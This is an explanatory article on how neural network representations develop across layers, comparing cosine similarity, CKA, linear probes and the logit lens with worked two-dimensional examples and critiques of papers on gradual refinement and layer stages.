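# How representations change through the layers of a deep network: cosine similarity to the final layer, linear probes and the logit lens

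## Layers, hidden states and three ways to compare them with the output

A deep neural network computes its answer in a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), transforms it using parameters learned in training, and passes the new vector to the next layer. The vector a layer outputs for a given input is called the hidden state at that layer, or the layer's representation or features. Users see only the final answer, but researchers can also inspect the intermediate vectors. Since about 2016, they have compared these vectors with the last one to learn how the answer develops from layer to layer.

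Much of that work relies on three measurements. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between an early hidden state and the final one. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a single layer. The logit lens applies the network's last step directly to an earlier hidden state, skipping the layers in between. All three yield a curve over depth, but the curves are not interchangeable and can disagree even in a network with only two numbers per layer.

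### How a hidden state becomes an answer

In the simplest design, a layer replaces its input with something new. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* that stacking more layers of this kind eventually made image classifiers worse, even on their training images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1000 classes, their plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of validation images, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer one. This was odd because the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and let the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not produce that solution.

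Their remedy was to make "change nothing" the easy option. A layer with a residual connection adds its output to its input:

h(next) = h + f(h)

If the best thing a layer can do is nothing, training only has to push f toward zero. With this change the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%, now well below the 27.88% of its 18-layer counterpart. He and colleagues also measured the learned f and found its responses generally small. (In practice the addition spans a block of two or more operations, and "layer" will mean such a block from here on.)

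If we expand the formula from the first layer, the hidden state is a running total. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a paper on language models, states as a proposition that the state after any layer equals the initial state plus all the updates so far, and that every component reads from that sum. Comparing an early hidden state with the final one makes sense mainly because the final state is the early state plus the later updates.

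Some residual networks do not carry a single running sum through all their layers. The image classifiers of He and colleagues are convolutional, so they hold a vector for each position in a grid over the image, and at intervals they shrink the grid and lengthen the vectors. At those points the shortcut has to pad the old state with zeros or multiply it by a matrix. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) contrasts this with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models and many image classifiers, where hidden states have the same length at every layer and each layer adds to them.

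A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an initial vector for each. It then keeps one hidden state per token. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block processes each token separately, and both add their results to the hidden state. A vision transformer works in much the same way, but on patches of an image instead of words. It usually has one extra "class token", whose final hidden state is used to classify the image.

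What remains is to turn the last hidden state, the final representation, into an answer. The final classifier is a matrix W with one row per class. The dot product of a row with the final representation gives that class a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum over all classes j

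The outputs are positive, add up to one and depend only on the differences between scores. In the convolutional networks of He and colleagues, the network averages its grid of vectors into a single vector and then applies a W with 1000 rows. In a language model, the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and W is called the unembedding matrix. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, in its largest version, hidden states of 1600 numbers. The hidden state at each token starts as an encoding of that token but must end up yielding the probabilities for the next one.

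Modern language models insert one more operation before W, the final normalisation. LayerNorm, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, subtracts the mean of the vector's own entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. A variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The full last step is then

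p = softmax(W norm(h))

where h is the final representation. Normalisation cancels the overall length of the vector and keeps its direction. That matters for comparisons across depth, because hidden states tend to get longer as they go. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, examined more than 30 language models and found roughly exponential growth in most of them.

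### The angle to the final layer

Cosine alignment is the cosine of the angle between an input's hidden state at some layer and the same input's final representation:

cos = ⟨h(ℓ), h(L)⟩ / (‖h(ℓ)‖ ‖h(L)‖)

Here ℓ is the layer being compared, L is the last layer, angle brackets denote the dot product, and double bars denote length. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, first subtract each layer's mean hidden state over all inputs, then compute the cosine for each input and average the results. Without the subtraction, the cosine could be high just because every vector at every layer shares a large constant component, which carries no information about any particular input.

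Cosine similarity requires no training or labels, but the vectors must have the same number of dimensions, so it can't directly compare layers of different sizes in a convolutional network. It also doesn't depend on the magnitude of the hidden state. A low cosine can reflect either lost information or a change of coordinates. If a layer held all the information in the final layer but with each vector rotated by 90 degrees, the cosine would be zero. Cosine similarity also doesn't account for how the final classifier uses each direction, so a difference in a direction the classifier ignores lowers the cosine as much as a difference in one that determines the answer.

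Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids the problem of rotation by comparing inputs with one another first. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, take the hidden states of many inputs at two layers, work out how similar each pair of inputs is at the first layer and again at the second, and ask whether the two patterns of similarity match. If the rows of X and Y are the hidden states at the two layers, with the mean removed, the linear version is

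CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

with ‖·‖ the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer or scaling it uniformly leaves the score alone, while stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it that way: they proved that a score which ignored every invertible linear map could not tell layers apart once the vectors were at least as long as the list of inputs. The price of CKA is that it describes a whole set of inputs and has no value for a single one.

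### A new classifier for every layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, asked how well a simple classifier could do with the hidden states of each layer. A researcher freezes the network, collects the hidden states of one layer for many labelled inputs, and fits

softmax(V h + b)

where V and b are new parameters that belong to the probe alone. Fitting means minimising cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. For a linear classifier this is a convex problem: it has no local minima that are worse than the global one, so a poor result reflects the layer and the data and not an unlucky training run. No signal flows back into the network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

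The labels can be the network's own classes or anything else, such as a word's part of speech. Information is linearly decodable from a layer if a probe recovers it on inputs it was not trained on.

A linear probe's accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can extract information about the label from a layer, not how much of that information the layer contains. In an ordinary feed-forward network, where each layer computes its output from the previous one, the information about the label can only stay the same or shrink with depth, by the data processing inequality. Yet Alain and Bengio found that probes did better at deeper layers. They explain the apparent conflict with a photograph of a lion. The raw bytes of the file, printed as digits, hold at least as much information as the picture on a screen, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

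Its main weakness comes from training the probe separately from the network. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows a correlation between hidden states and labels, but doesn't show whether the network uses it. The probe may also have learned the task from its own training data. One check Belinkov reviews is to train a second probe on the same inputs with randomised labels, which it can only memorise. The gap between the two accuracies is called selectivity, and it tends to be high for linear probes and low for more complex ones. Another check is to probe a network with random weights, since a fair amount can be decoded even from random features. Probes can also miss changes between layers. Each layer gets its own V, so if the network moves a piece of information from one direction to another, the next probe learns the new direction and the accuracy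 curve stays flat.

### The network's own classifier, applied early

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried something that takes no training at all. Since hidden states in GPT-2 have the same length at every layer, one can feed any of them to the final classifier and see which tokens come out. The logit lens is

softmax(W norm(h(ℓ)))

with the network's own W and its own final normalisation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the same formula from the running total. The final representation is h(ℓ) plus all the updates from later layers; set those updates to zero, and what remains is the lens. It therefore gives the answer the network would produce if every later layer did nothing. Reading all the layers in this way gives a sequence of probability distributions, which Belrose and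 colleagues call the prediction trajectory.

To say how far one of these distributions is from the final one, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) log( p(k) / q(k) )

KL divergence is zero when p and q agree and grows as q gives lower probability to outcomes that are likely under p. After readers objected, nostalgebraist conceded in an addendum that it is not a distance. Swapping p and q changes the value, and the divergence from one distribution to another can be larger than the sum of the divergences going through a third. A large drop in KL divergence between two layers is therefore not quite the same as a long step along a path.

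Ferrando and colleagues point out that the lens's unembedding matrix can be regarded as the weights of a probe whose classes are the tokens, though these weights are fixed and fit the last layer. *interpreting GPT* illustrates the consequence with a thought experiment. Imagine a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily and the next layer compensates for the rotation. No information is lost and the output is the same, but the lens would print nonsense at every layer except the last. The post gives two reasons why real networks mostly avoid this. The residual connection makes it easy to leave the coordinates unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, favours spreading a computation over many small changes. Neither guarantees that the coordinates stay the same, so a poor lens reading can mean either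 that the network has not yet computed the answer or that the answer is present in a form the final classifier does not decode.

### An example with two numbers per layer

Suppose a network has three layers, two-dimensional hidden states, and two classes, A and B. The final classifier has the rows (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, and the network uses no normalisation. Every input of class A has the hidden state (0, 1) after the first layer, (1, 1) after the second and (3, 0) after the third. Class B has as many inputs as A, and their hidden states are the negatives of A's, so the mean of each layer is zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

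| Layer | Class A | Class B | Probe accuracy | Cosine alignment | Logit lens: probability of A, for an A input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 100% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 100% | 1 | 0.998 |

The probe can separate the classes at every layer, using the second coordinate at the first layer, either coordinate at the second, and the first coordinate at the third. The cosine is 0 at the first layer because (0, 1) is at right angles to (3, 0). It rises to 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees, at the second layer and to 1 at the third. For the lens, the score of A is the first coordinate and the score of B is its negative. Both scores are 0 at the first layer, so the softmax gives A a probability of 0.5. At the second layer the scores are 1 and −1, which gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and at the third they are 3 and −3, which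 gives 0.998.

The three measures differ on when this network has the answer. The probe shows that a linear rule can separate the classes from the first layer on. The lens shows whether the network would answer correctly if it stopped at a given layer, and at the first layer it would do no better than chance. The cosine uses neither the labels nor the output. It measures how close the vector is to its final direction, and after two layers the vector has turned halfway toward it. All three curves are correct, but they answer different questions. If a paper reports only one of them and concludes that the answer "emerges" at some layer, that conclusion depends on the choice of measure, which may not have been deliberate.

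If a first-layer state were (0, 0), with no information about the class, the lens would also give 0.50, so it cannot distinguish missing information from information in the second coordinate, which it does not read. CKA between any two of the layers is 1, because the two classes are opposite each other at every layer and CKA ignores rotation. The KL divergence of the lens's distribution from the final one falls from 0.68 to 0.11 to 0 (with natural logarithms), so most of the gap closes in the first step, although the state moves more than twice as far in the second. Adding the constant vector (0, 10) to every state changes neither the classes nor the lens readings, but a cosine taken without subtracting the mean then starts at 0.96 instead of 0. With an RMSNorm before the classifier, the last lens value would be 0.94 instead of 0.998, so part of the apparent confidence at the third layer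 came from the length of the vector.

### Four things "smooth" can mean

Researchers often describe the hidden state as travelling, because the residual formula h + f(h) adds a displacement to the current state. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) notes that this looks like one step of Euler's method, a standard way to compute the path of a moving point by repeatedly adding short displacements to its position. Treating layers as moments in time raises the question of whether the motion is smooth. But the formula doesn't require f to be small, and "smooth" has at least four meanings in this literature.

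The hidden state can change only slightly between neighbouring layers. In *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026) measure this change by the cosine between the states before and after a layer, rescaled so that 0 is no turn and 1 is a full reversal. In the middle layers of the language models they tested, most values are below 0.1, a turn of less than about 37 degrees. The last layer turns the state much more. A small turn can still be a large change in distance if the vectors get longer with depth, since a late layer can then move the state far while barely changing its direction.

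A second meaning is that cosine similarity to the final layer rises at every layer. Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem of this form under an assumption about the solution training finds, and they acknowledge that individual inputs may deviate from it in practice. Average similarity over thousands of inputs can rise at every layer even when it rises and falls for many of those inputs.

Smoothness can also mean that the path is straight. One way to measure this is by the turning angle between one step and the next. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, report mean turns of 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15 to 18 degrees) for prompts that differ only in wording, and 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees) for prompts that call for reasoning or analogy. They tested 150 short prompts on three small language models, mostly averaging the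 hidden states over each prompt's tokens. Small turns can still add up to a large bend if they are all in the same direction, so *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) also compares the total length of the path with the direct distance from start to finish.

Aubry and colleagues use a related quantity, the line-shape score. They rescale every step to length one, keeping its direction, and divide the number of steps by the straight-line distance between the start and end of the rescaled path. A perfectly straight path scores 1. The language models averaged 6.54 before training and 4.25 after. For comparison, 32 steps all at right angles to each other would score 5.7. Training therefore straightens the path but leaves it far from a line. Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, find straighter paths in residual image classifiers, where the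 successive states of an input lie close to a line and are evenly spaced along it. This is part of a wider pattern that disappears when they remove the residual connections.

Finally, some authors mean that accuracy rises steadily with depth, as Alain and Bengio found for probes on image classifiers. The accuracy of the logit lens can also be measured at each layer, and it may not follow the same pattern.

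Evidence for one of these claims is mostly not evidence for another. A vector that turns by 4 degrees at each of 90 layers takes only small steps, but it goes around a full circle, so its cosine alignment falls from 1 to −1 and climbs back. A network that rotated its coordinates at random between layers would take very large steps without changing the probes' accuracy. The one exception is that a vector moving forward along a straight line also turns steadily toward its end point, if the angle is measured from a fixed origin. The two-number network is smooth only in some senses. Its path is nearly straight (3.24 units long, against a direct distance of 3.16) and its cosine rises at every layer, but each step turns the vector by 45 degrees, and the probe accuracy cannot rise because it starts at 100%.

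Researchers interpret such curves from real networks in three broad ways. The first is gradual refinement, in which each layer moves the hidden state a little closer to the final representation. The second is that the layers form distinct stages with different functions and comparatively sharp changes between them. The third is that part of what the curves show comes from using cosine similarity, linear probes and the logit lens, and would look different with other tools.

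## The view that each layer moves a little closer to the final representation

On the gradual-refinement view, each layer moves the hidden state slightly closer to the final representation. Supporters base this view partly on how networks are built and trained and partly on measurements. Jiang and colleagues also use two theorems to argue that if the hidden state follows a straight path through the layers, the probability of the correct answer rises steadily.

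### Why training might prefer small steps

A residual layer whose weights are all zero leaves its input unchanged, whereas a plain layer with zero weights gives the same output for every input. Gai and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, combine this fact with weight decay. They assign each network an energy proportional to the sum of the squared lengths of all its steps. Ten steps of length 1 in a straight line contribute 10 to that sum, while a single step of length 10 contributes 100. For a fixed start and end, the energy is lowest when every input travels in a straight line at constant speed. The geodesic in the title is the shortest route of this kind between two distributions of hidden states.

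They then show that the weights of a residual block put an upper limit on the length of its step, so a penalty on large weights also limits the energy. This fails in a plain network, because small weights can still produce a large displacement.

Gai and Zhang write only that the argument "suggests" a bias toward low-energy paths. An upper limit on the energy doesn't show that training finds the path with the least. The blocks they analyse also multiply the state by two weight matrices in turn, so dividing each matrix by √2 halves both the block's output and its weight-decay penalty. One long step and many short ones in the same direction would therefore incur about the same total penalty, though weight decay would still discourage detours. Gai and Zhang get back to squared step lengths by assuming a fixed upper limit on the weights.

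Li and Papyan's observations are better evidence for small steps. They studied residual image classifiers that generalise well, and examined the matrix of derivatives of each block's output with respect to its input. The matrix's largest singular value measures how strongly the block can respond to a small change in its input. This value shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's depth, so blocks in a network twice as deep are about half as responsive. They derive the pattern mathematically only for two classes, in a simplified model that optimises the derivative matrices directly instead of the weights.

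### Residual blocks as steps downhill

Small steps could still lead nowhere in particular. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give a reason to expect them to reduce the error. Let L(h) be the loss the network would have if the final classifier read the state h directly. If a block's output f(h) is small, then

L(h + f(h)) ≈ L(h) + f(h) · ∇L(h)

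where ∇L(h) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Repeating this for every block shows that the final loss is approximately the early loss plus a sum of such dot products. Training lowers the final loss, so it should push each dot product below zero, which means that each block should move the state at least partly downhill. This is what they call iterative inference. It resembles gradient descent, except that the hidden state moves and the weights stay fixed.

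To test this, they trained four kinds of residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They then measured the cosine between each block's output and the gradient at its input. The cosine was negative for every block, and more negative in later blocks. When they attached the classifier after successive blocks of the last stage, accuracy rose gradually.

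For the last block of a 110-layer network, the reported cosine between the block's output and the gradient of the loss is around −0.1. The hidden state there has 4096 numbers, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in either direction, so this is not chance. But the output is still about 84 degrees from the downhill direction. Nearly all of it is perpendicular to that direction, and the first-order argument does not explain what that part is for.

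Jastrzębski and colleagues also looked at which inputs the late blocks help. They defined borderline examples as those whose classification would flip with a change of less than 10% in probability, and found that the next block corrected many of them. They then ran the last block for 20 extra steps, scaling down its output to keep the state from growing out of control. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, and the loss on the whole test set got worse.

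If the later blocks all made the same kind of correction, they should be able to share weights. Sharing alone worked badly, but the results improved when each repetition had its own normalisation parameters and statistics. A 110-layer network that shared weights in this way reached a test error of 6.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.13% for the ordinary version, which had three times as many parameters. So the corrections are similar enough for the blocks to share most of their weights, with some loss of accuracy.

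The early blocks fit this view less well. In two of the four architectures, the first block added an update up to twice as long as the state it received, and removing it ruined the network's accuracy. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks tend to build new representations and later ones refine them. This effect was much weaker in the two architectures that had extra convolutions between stages, apparently because those convolutions built some of the new representations.

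### Cosine similarity through a vision transformer

Jiang and colleagues measured how close each layer's representation is to the final one. They trained DeiT-S, a small vision transformer with 12 layers and hidden states of 384 numbers, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. For each layer, they computed the class token's cosine alignment and CKA with the last layer, and the accuracy of the final classifier applied at that layer. All three rose with depth on both datasets.

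CKA ignores rotations and cosine similarity does not, so Jiang and colleagues infer from the agreement between the two measures that representations rotate little or not at all between layers. They attribute this to the residual connections. To test this, they trained two 9-layer networks without attention, one with residual connections and one without, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. CKA followed the accuracy of the final classifier only in the network with residual connections, while cosine similarity followed it in both. This is what we would expect if residual connections keep the coordinates the same from layer to layer, but it is a single comparison on an easy task.

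Jiang and colleagues also compared every pair of layers. On CIFAR-10, the early layers changed the state a lot, and the later ones formed a plateau where all layers were similar to one another. On ImageNet, similarity was high only between nearby layers and fell steadily with distance, with no plateau. They interpreted the plateau as a sign that some late layers are redundant, and the ImageNet pattern as continuous refinement. They found a similar rise toward the last layer in both the image and text halves of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

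On both datasets, the average cosine between distant layers was close to zero, as it would be for unrelated vectors. Two random directions in 384 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.05 in absolute value. The early states are therefore not rough copies of the final state, at least in direction. Each layer may move the state a little closer to the final one, but together the layers turn it by about a right angle.

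A rising cosine is also weaker evidence for refinement than it appears. Suppose the hidden state starts at zero and each of 12 layers adds a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the earlier ones. No layer refines or corrects what earlier layers added. The cosine between the state after ℓ layers and the final state is still √(ℓ/12), which is 0.50 after three layers, 0.71 after six and 0.87 after nine. It rises because each successive state contains more of the terms in the final sum. For the same reason, the states at any two layers are more similar the closer the layers are. The curves of Jiang and colleagues are compatible with refinement, but they would look much the same if the layers just added unrelated vectors.

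### What follows from a straight path

The first theorem of Jiang and colleagues explains the rising cosine by a straight path. They assume that, by the end of training, the transformer has learned the geodesic of Gai and Zhang, so that each input's hidden state is

h(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/L) h(0) + (ℓ/L) h(L)

Then, for any three layers in order, the third layer's representation has a higher cosine similarity to the second's than to the first's. This holds when the third layer is the final one, so cosine similarity to the final layer rises at every step.

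The proof assumes that the first and last states both have length 1, which is unrealistic for networks whose hidden states grow with depth. It also contains an algebra mistake, but neither problem affects the conclusion. As the current state moves in a straight line toward the final state, the angle between them, measured at the origin, can only shrink, whatever their lengths. (If the origin lies on the same line as the two states, the angle does not change gradually.) The theorem also holds after subtracting each layer's mean, as long as every input moves at the same rate.

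So the theorem depends on the assumption that the path is straight. Jiang and colleagues say Gai and Zhang proved that residual networks with weight decay attempt to learn the geodesic, but the argument about energy supports only a weaker claim. Gai and Zhang also derive their result for simple residual blocks without attention. Aubry and colleagues measured straightness in language models, and the scores were far from those of a straight line. Jiang and colleagues allow for exceptions among individual inputs, and they found a few whose representations at distant layers had negative cosine similarity.

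Even a perfectly straight path at constant speed can produce very different cosine curves. Take two paths in the plane, each divided into three equal steps:

| Path | Start | After one step | After two steps | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From (0, 1) to (3, 0) | 0 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1 |
| From (0, 3) to (1, 0) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 1 |

Both paths have the same length and consist of steps 1.05 units long. Their curves differ because of the lengths of the vectors. If the start and end are at right angles, the cosine similarity to the final state after a fraction t of the path is t / √(t² + r²(1 − t)²), where r is the length of the first state divided by the length of the last. When r is small, the component in the final direction soon becomes much larger than the component in the starting direction, so the curve flattens early. When r is large, the cosine stays low until near the end.

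On the first path, the cosine reaches 0.99 with a third of the distance still to go, so a plateau doesn't prove that the remaining layers do nothing. Since hidden states usually get longer with depth, a straight path should produce an early rise followed by a plateau. Jiang and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that the later layers still contribute. When they applied the final classifier to each layer, accuracy on the training images kept rising until the last of the 12 layers. The different patterns on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet could come from differences in how much of the path each layer covers, in how the lengths change, or in both.

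### From a smaller angle to a higher probability

A smaller angle to the final representation does not by itself imply a better answer, so Jiang and colleagues connect the two using neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the final representations of one class nearly coincide, and they line up with that class's row of the final classifier. The rows of different classes are as far apart as possible. If there are K classes and each row has length 1, every pair of rows has a cosine of −1/(K − 1), so with ten classes any two rows are about 96 degrees apart.

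According to the second theorem, if neural collapse holds and cosine alignment with the final representation rises from one layer to the next, the probability of the correct class, read with the logit lens, also rises. The proof uses the fact that, under neural collapse, the final representation points along the classifier's row for the correct class. A state that turns toward the final representation therefore also turns toward that row. If the state's length is unchanged, its dot product with the row, which is the correct class's score, rises by some amount δ. Every other class's score then falls by δ/(K − 1), so the softmax gives the correct class a higher probability.

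The appendix uses two further assumptions, one of which is that the hidden state has the same length at both layers. Without it, the theorem fails even with two classes. Suppose the classifier has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which satisfy neural collapse exactly, and the state moves from (3, 3) to (1, 0.1). The cosine with the first row rises from 0.71 to 0.995, but the first class's score falls from 3 to 1 and its probability falls from 0.998 to 0.88.

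Normalisation largely removes this problem. With an RMSNorm before the classifier, the same move raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.94, because the representation's length no longer affects the classifier's output. The formula in the theorem leaves out normalisation, but most language models and vision transformers use it, so the assumption about length may be the least troubling one in practice.

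The other assumption is that the step favours no particular wrong class. Jiang and colleagues write the step as a multiple of the correct row plus a part orthogonal to every row. A real layer might instead raise the correct score a little and one wrong class's score a lot. With four classes, the first of them correct, the scores could go from (1, 0.5, 0.5, −2) to (1.1, 1.24, −1.17, −1.17) with no change in the length of the hidden state. The cosine with the first row rises, but the probability of the first class falls from 0.44 to 0.42, and the second class becomes the most probable.

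Neural collapse also requires enough dimensions. K equally separated rows need K − 1 dimensions, so three form a triangle in a plane and four form a tetrahedron in three dimensions. DeiT-S, which Jiang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, has 384 dimensions and can hold at most 385 such rows. The theorem's exact geometry is therefore possible for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the 1000 classes of ImageNet. It is also impossible in typical language models, which have far more tokens than dimensions. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 dimensions for 50,257 tokens.

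A weaker version of the claim can still hold. If all rows have the same length, a step along the correct row raises the correct score more than any other score. But with more classes than dimensions, the rows will usually span the whole space, so every direction affects some score. The step would have to point exactly along the correct row, which is unlikely in a real layer. In language, the same words can also continue in several ways, so training text does not give each context one correct class for its final representation to converge to.

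Jiang and colleagues use the second theorem to explain what Geva and colleagues called saturation events in language models. An input's saturation layer is the first layer from which the lens's top prediction always matches the final answer. Under the theorem's assumptions, once the correct class ranks first, it gains at every later layer while its rivals all lose by the same amount, so none can overtake it. A rising probability alone would not guarantee this, since a rival's could rise faster.

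Every input has a saturation layer, because the last layer's prediction is the final prediction, so only how early saturation comes counts as evidence. In DeiT-S, Jiang and colleagues found that higher cosine alignment went with more early saturation. They also show saturation in two Llama 3 models, with 28 and 32 layers, on the same prompt. On ImageNet, however, when they let an image exit as soon as the lens's top probability passed a threshold, most images in an ordinarily trained vision transformer didn't exit until the last layer. With a training method that applies the final classifier at every layer, most exited early. These results support a link between cosine alignment and the prediction, but they don't show that the prediction usually settles long before the last layer.

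### Equal progress in separating the classes

Another line of evidence ignores the final direction altogether and asks how well each layer separates the classes. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, compare the spread of hidden states within each class with the spread between class means. If S(w) is the covariance within classes and S(b) the covariance of the class means, their measure is

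D = Tr( S(w) S(b)⁺ )

where Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse, needed because S(b) has no ordinary one. D is large when the classes overlap and small when each forms a tight cluster. They found that it shrinks by roughly the same factor ρ at every layer:

D(ℓ) ≈ ρ^ℓ D(0)

Their main experiments used networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers without residual connections, trained on 1000 images of clothing in ten classes. The correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of D was between −0.997 and −1. In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so D halved every 3.45 layers. The law also held approximately in several convolutional image classifiers, and in residual networks once He and Su counted whole blocks instead of single layers. In a 20-layer network, the law emerged only after about 100 passes through the training data, well before neural collapse.

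This regularity should be treated with caution, partly because He and Su trained each network with five or seven different learning rates and kept the one that fitted the law best. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the law holds. They trained one network in two separate halves as an example of the law failing, and it still had a correlation of −0.971. The law disappeared without batch normalisation (which rescales each feature using the current batch of inputs), was less clear in an 18-layer residual network, and did not appear in the language model BERT. D is also roughly unchanged by invertible linear maps, so the classes can separate at a steady rate while the representation rotates a lot between layers. The law therefore supports gradual progress toward separable classes, which is a weaker claim than gradual movement toward the final representation.

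Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, treat the law as one case among several. They varied how nonlinear a network's layers were and how noisy its training was, adjusting the noise through the learning rate, the batch size, random errors in the data, or dropout (switching off random units). The deeper layers did most of the separating when nonlinearity was strong and noise was low, while the earlier layers did most of it when nonlinearity was weak and noise was high. The layers contributed equally only between these two extremes.

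They model this with a chain of blocks joined by springs and pulled from one end. The stretch of each spring represents how much one layer separates the classes. Without friction, all springs stretch equally. Friction, which represents nonlinearity, absorbs some of the pull at each block, so each spring stretches more than the one before it by μ/k, where μ is the friction and k the stiffness. Shaking the chain reduces the effective friction and makes the springs stretch more evenly. In their networks on MNIST, test accuracy was highest when each layer contributed about equally to separating the classes. Gradual refinement may therefore be more typical of well-tuned networks than of deep networks in general.

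### Small steps in masked diffusion language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, but a recent study extends the view to masked diffusion language models. These models start with a sequence of masked tokens and fill them in, in no fixed order, over repeated passes through the network. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the hidden states of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, as it solves ten school mathematics problems.

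The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.930, a turn of about 22 degrees. The curves had a similar shape on two other tasks and in the base version of the model. The cosines were computed without subtracting the mean, which could have raised the average, as could a few very large coordinates. Small turns between neighbouring layers also don't show whether the representation is moving toward its final state.

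Zhong and colleagues therefore also compared each layer's update with the displacement from the state before that update to the final state. The cosine was positive, which they interpret as movement toward the final representation instead of sideways drift. But this displacement includes the update itself. If m updates of equal length remain, all at right angles to one another, the cosine is 1/√m, which is 0.18 with 32 left and 0.5 with four. For the last update it is always 1. Drift would therefore also give a positive cosine, and only values clearly above this baseline would show that the updates are directed toward a common end point.

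The logit lens predictions support this view better. Early layers predicted the final text poorly, and accuracy increased mostly in the late layers, where more tokens changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. This fits the idea that layers near the output refine the prediction, but the progress the logit lens can detect is quite uneven across layers.

They also removed blocks to see how much the model depended on each. The intact model solved seven of the ten problems. Removing one block reduced accuracy to 60.9% on average, removing two neighbouring blocks to 48.8%, and removing four to 28.8%. These figures are rough because there were so few problems, but many blocks seem to contribute, some more than others. The model solved three problems without four middle blocks, one without the last four, and none without the first four. The first attention operation mattered far more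 than any other. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the first block turns separate token vectors into a state that reflects their context, and that small corrections begin only after that.

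## The view that depth is divided into distinct stages

Zhong and colleagues suspected that the first block of their language model does a job that later blocks do not. The stage view extends this idea to the whole network, holding that layers at different depths do different kinds of work and that researchers can tell roughly where one stage ends and the next begins. If so, similarity to the final layer could rise steadily even as the layers' work changes several times.

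### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences by either removing one layer, so that the residual connection carried the hidden state past it unchanged, or swapping two neighbouring layers. They did this at every depth in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models.

Deleting a layer or swapping two left the models with 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, without any retraining. That range must exclude the first layer, because disturbing it ruined the output of every model, spreading probability over many tokens rather than concentrating it on a wrong one. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. The models tolerated both changes in the layers between, where swapping did less damage than deleting.

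A little algebra shows what a harmless swap means. If two neighbouring layers add f and g, the normal and swapped orders give

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)) and h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

Swapping two neighbouring layers changes the result only to the extent that each layer responds to the other's update. When a swap does little harm, the two layers probably work almost independently. Layers that make small refinements would also tolerate swapping, so the robustness of the middle layers is not evidence against the view that representations change gradually. The greater harm from swaps near the first and last layers is harder to explain on that view.

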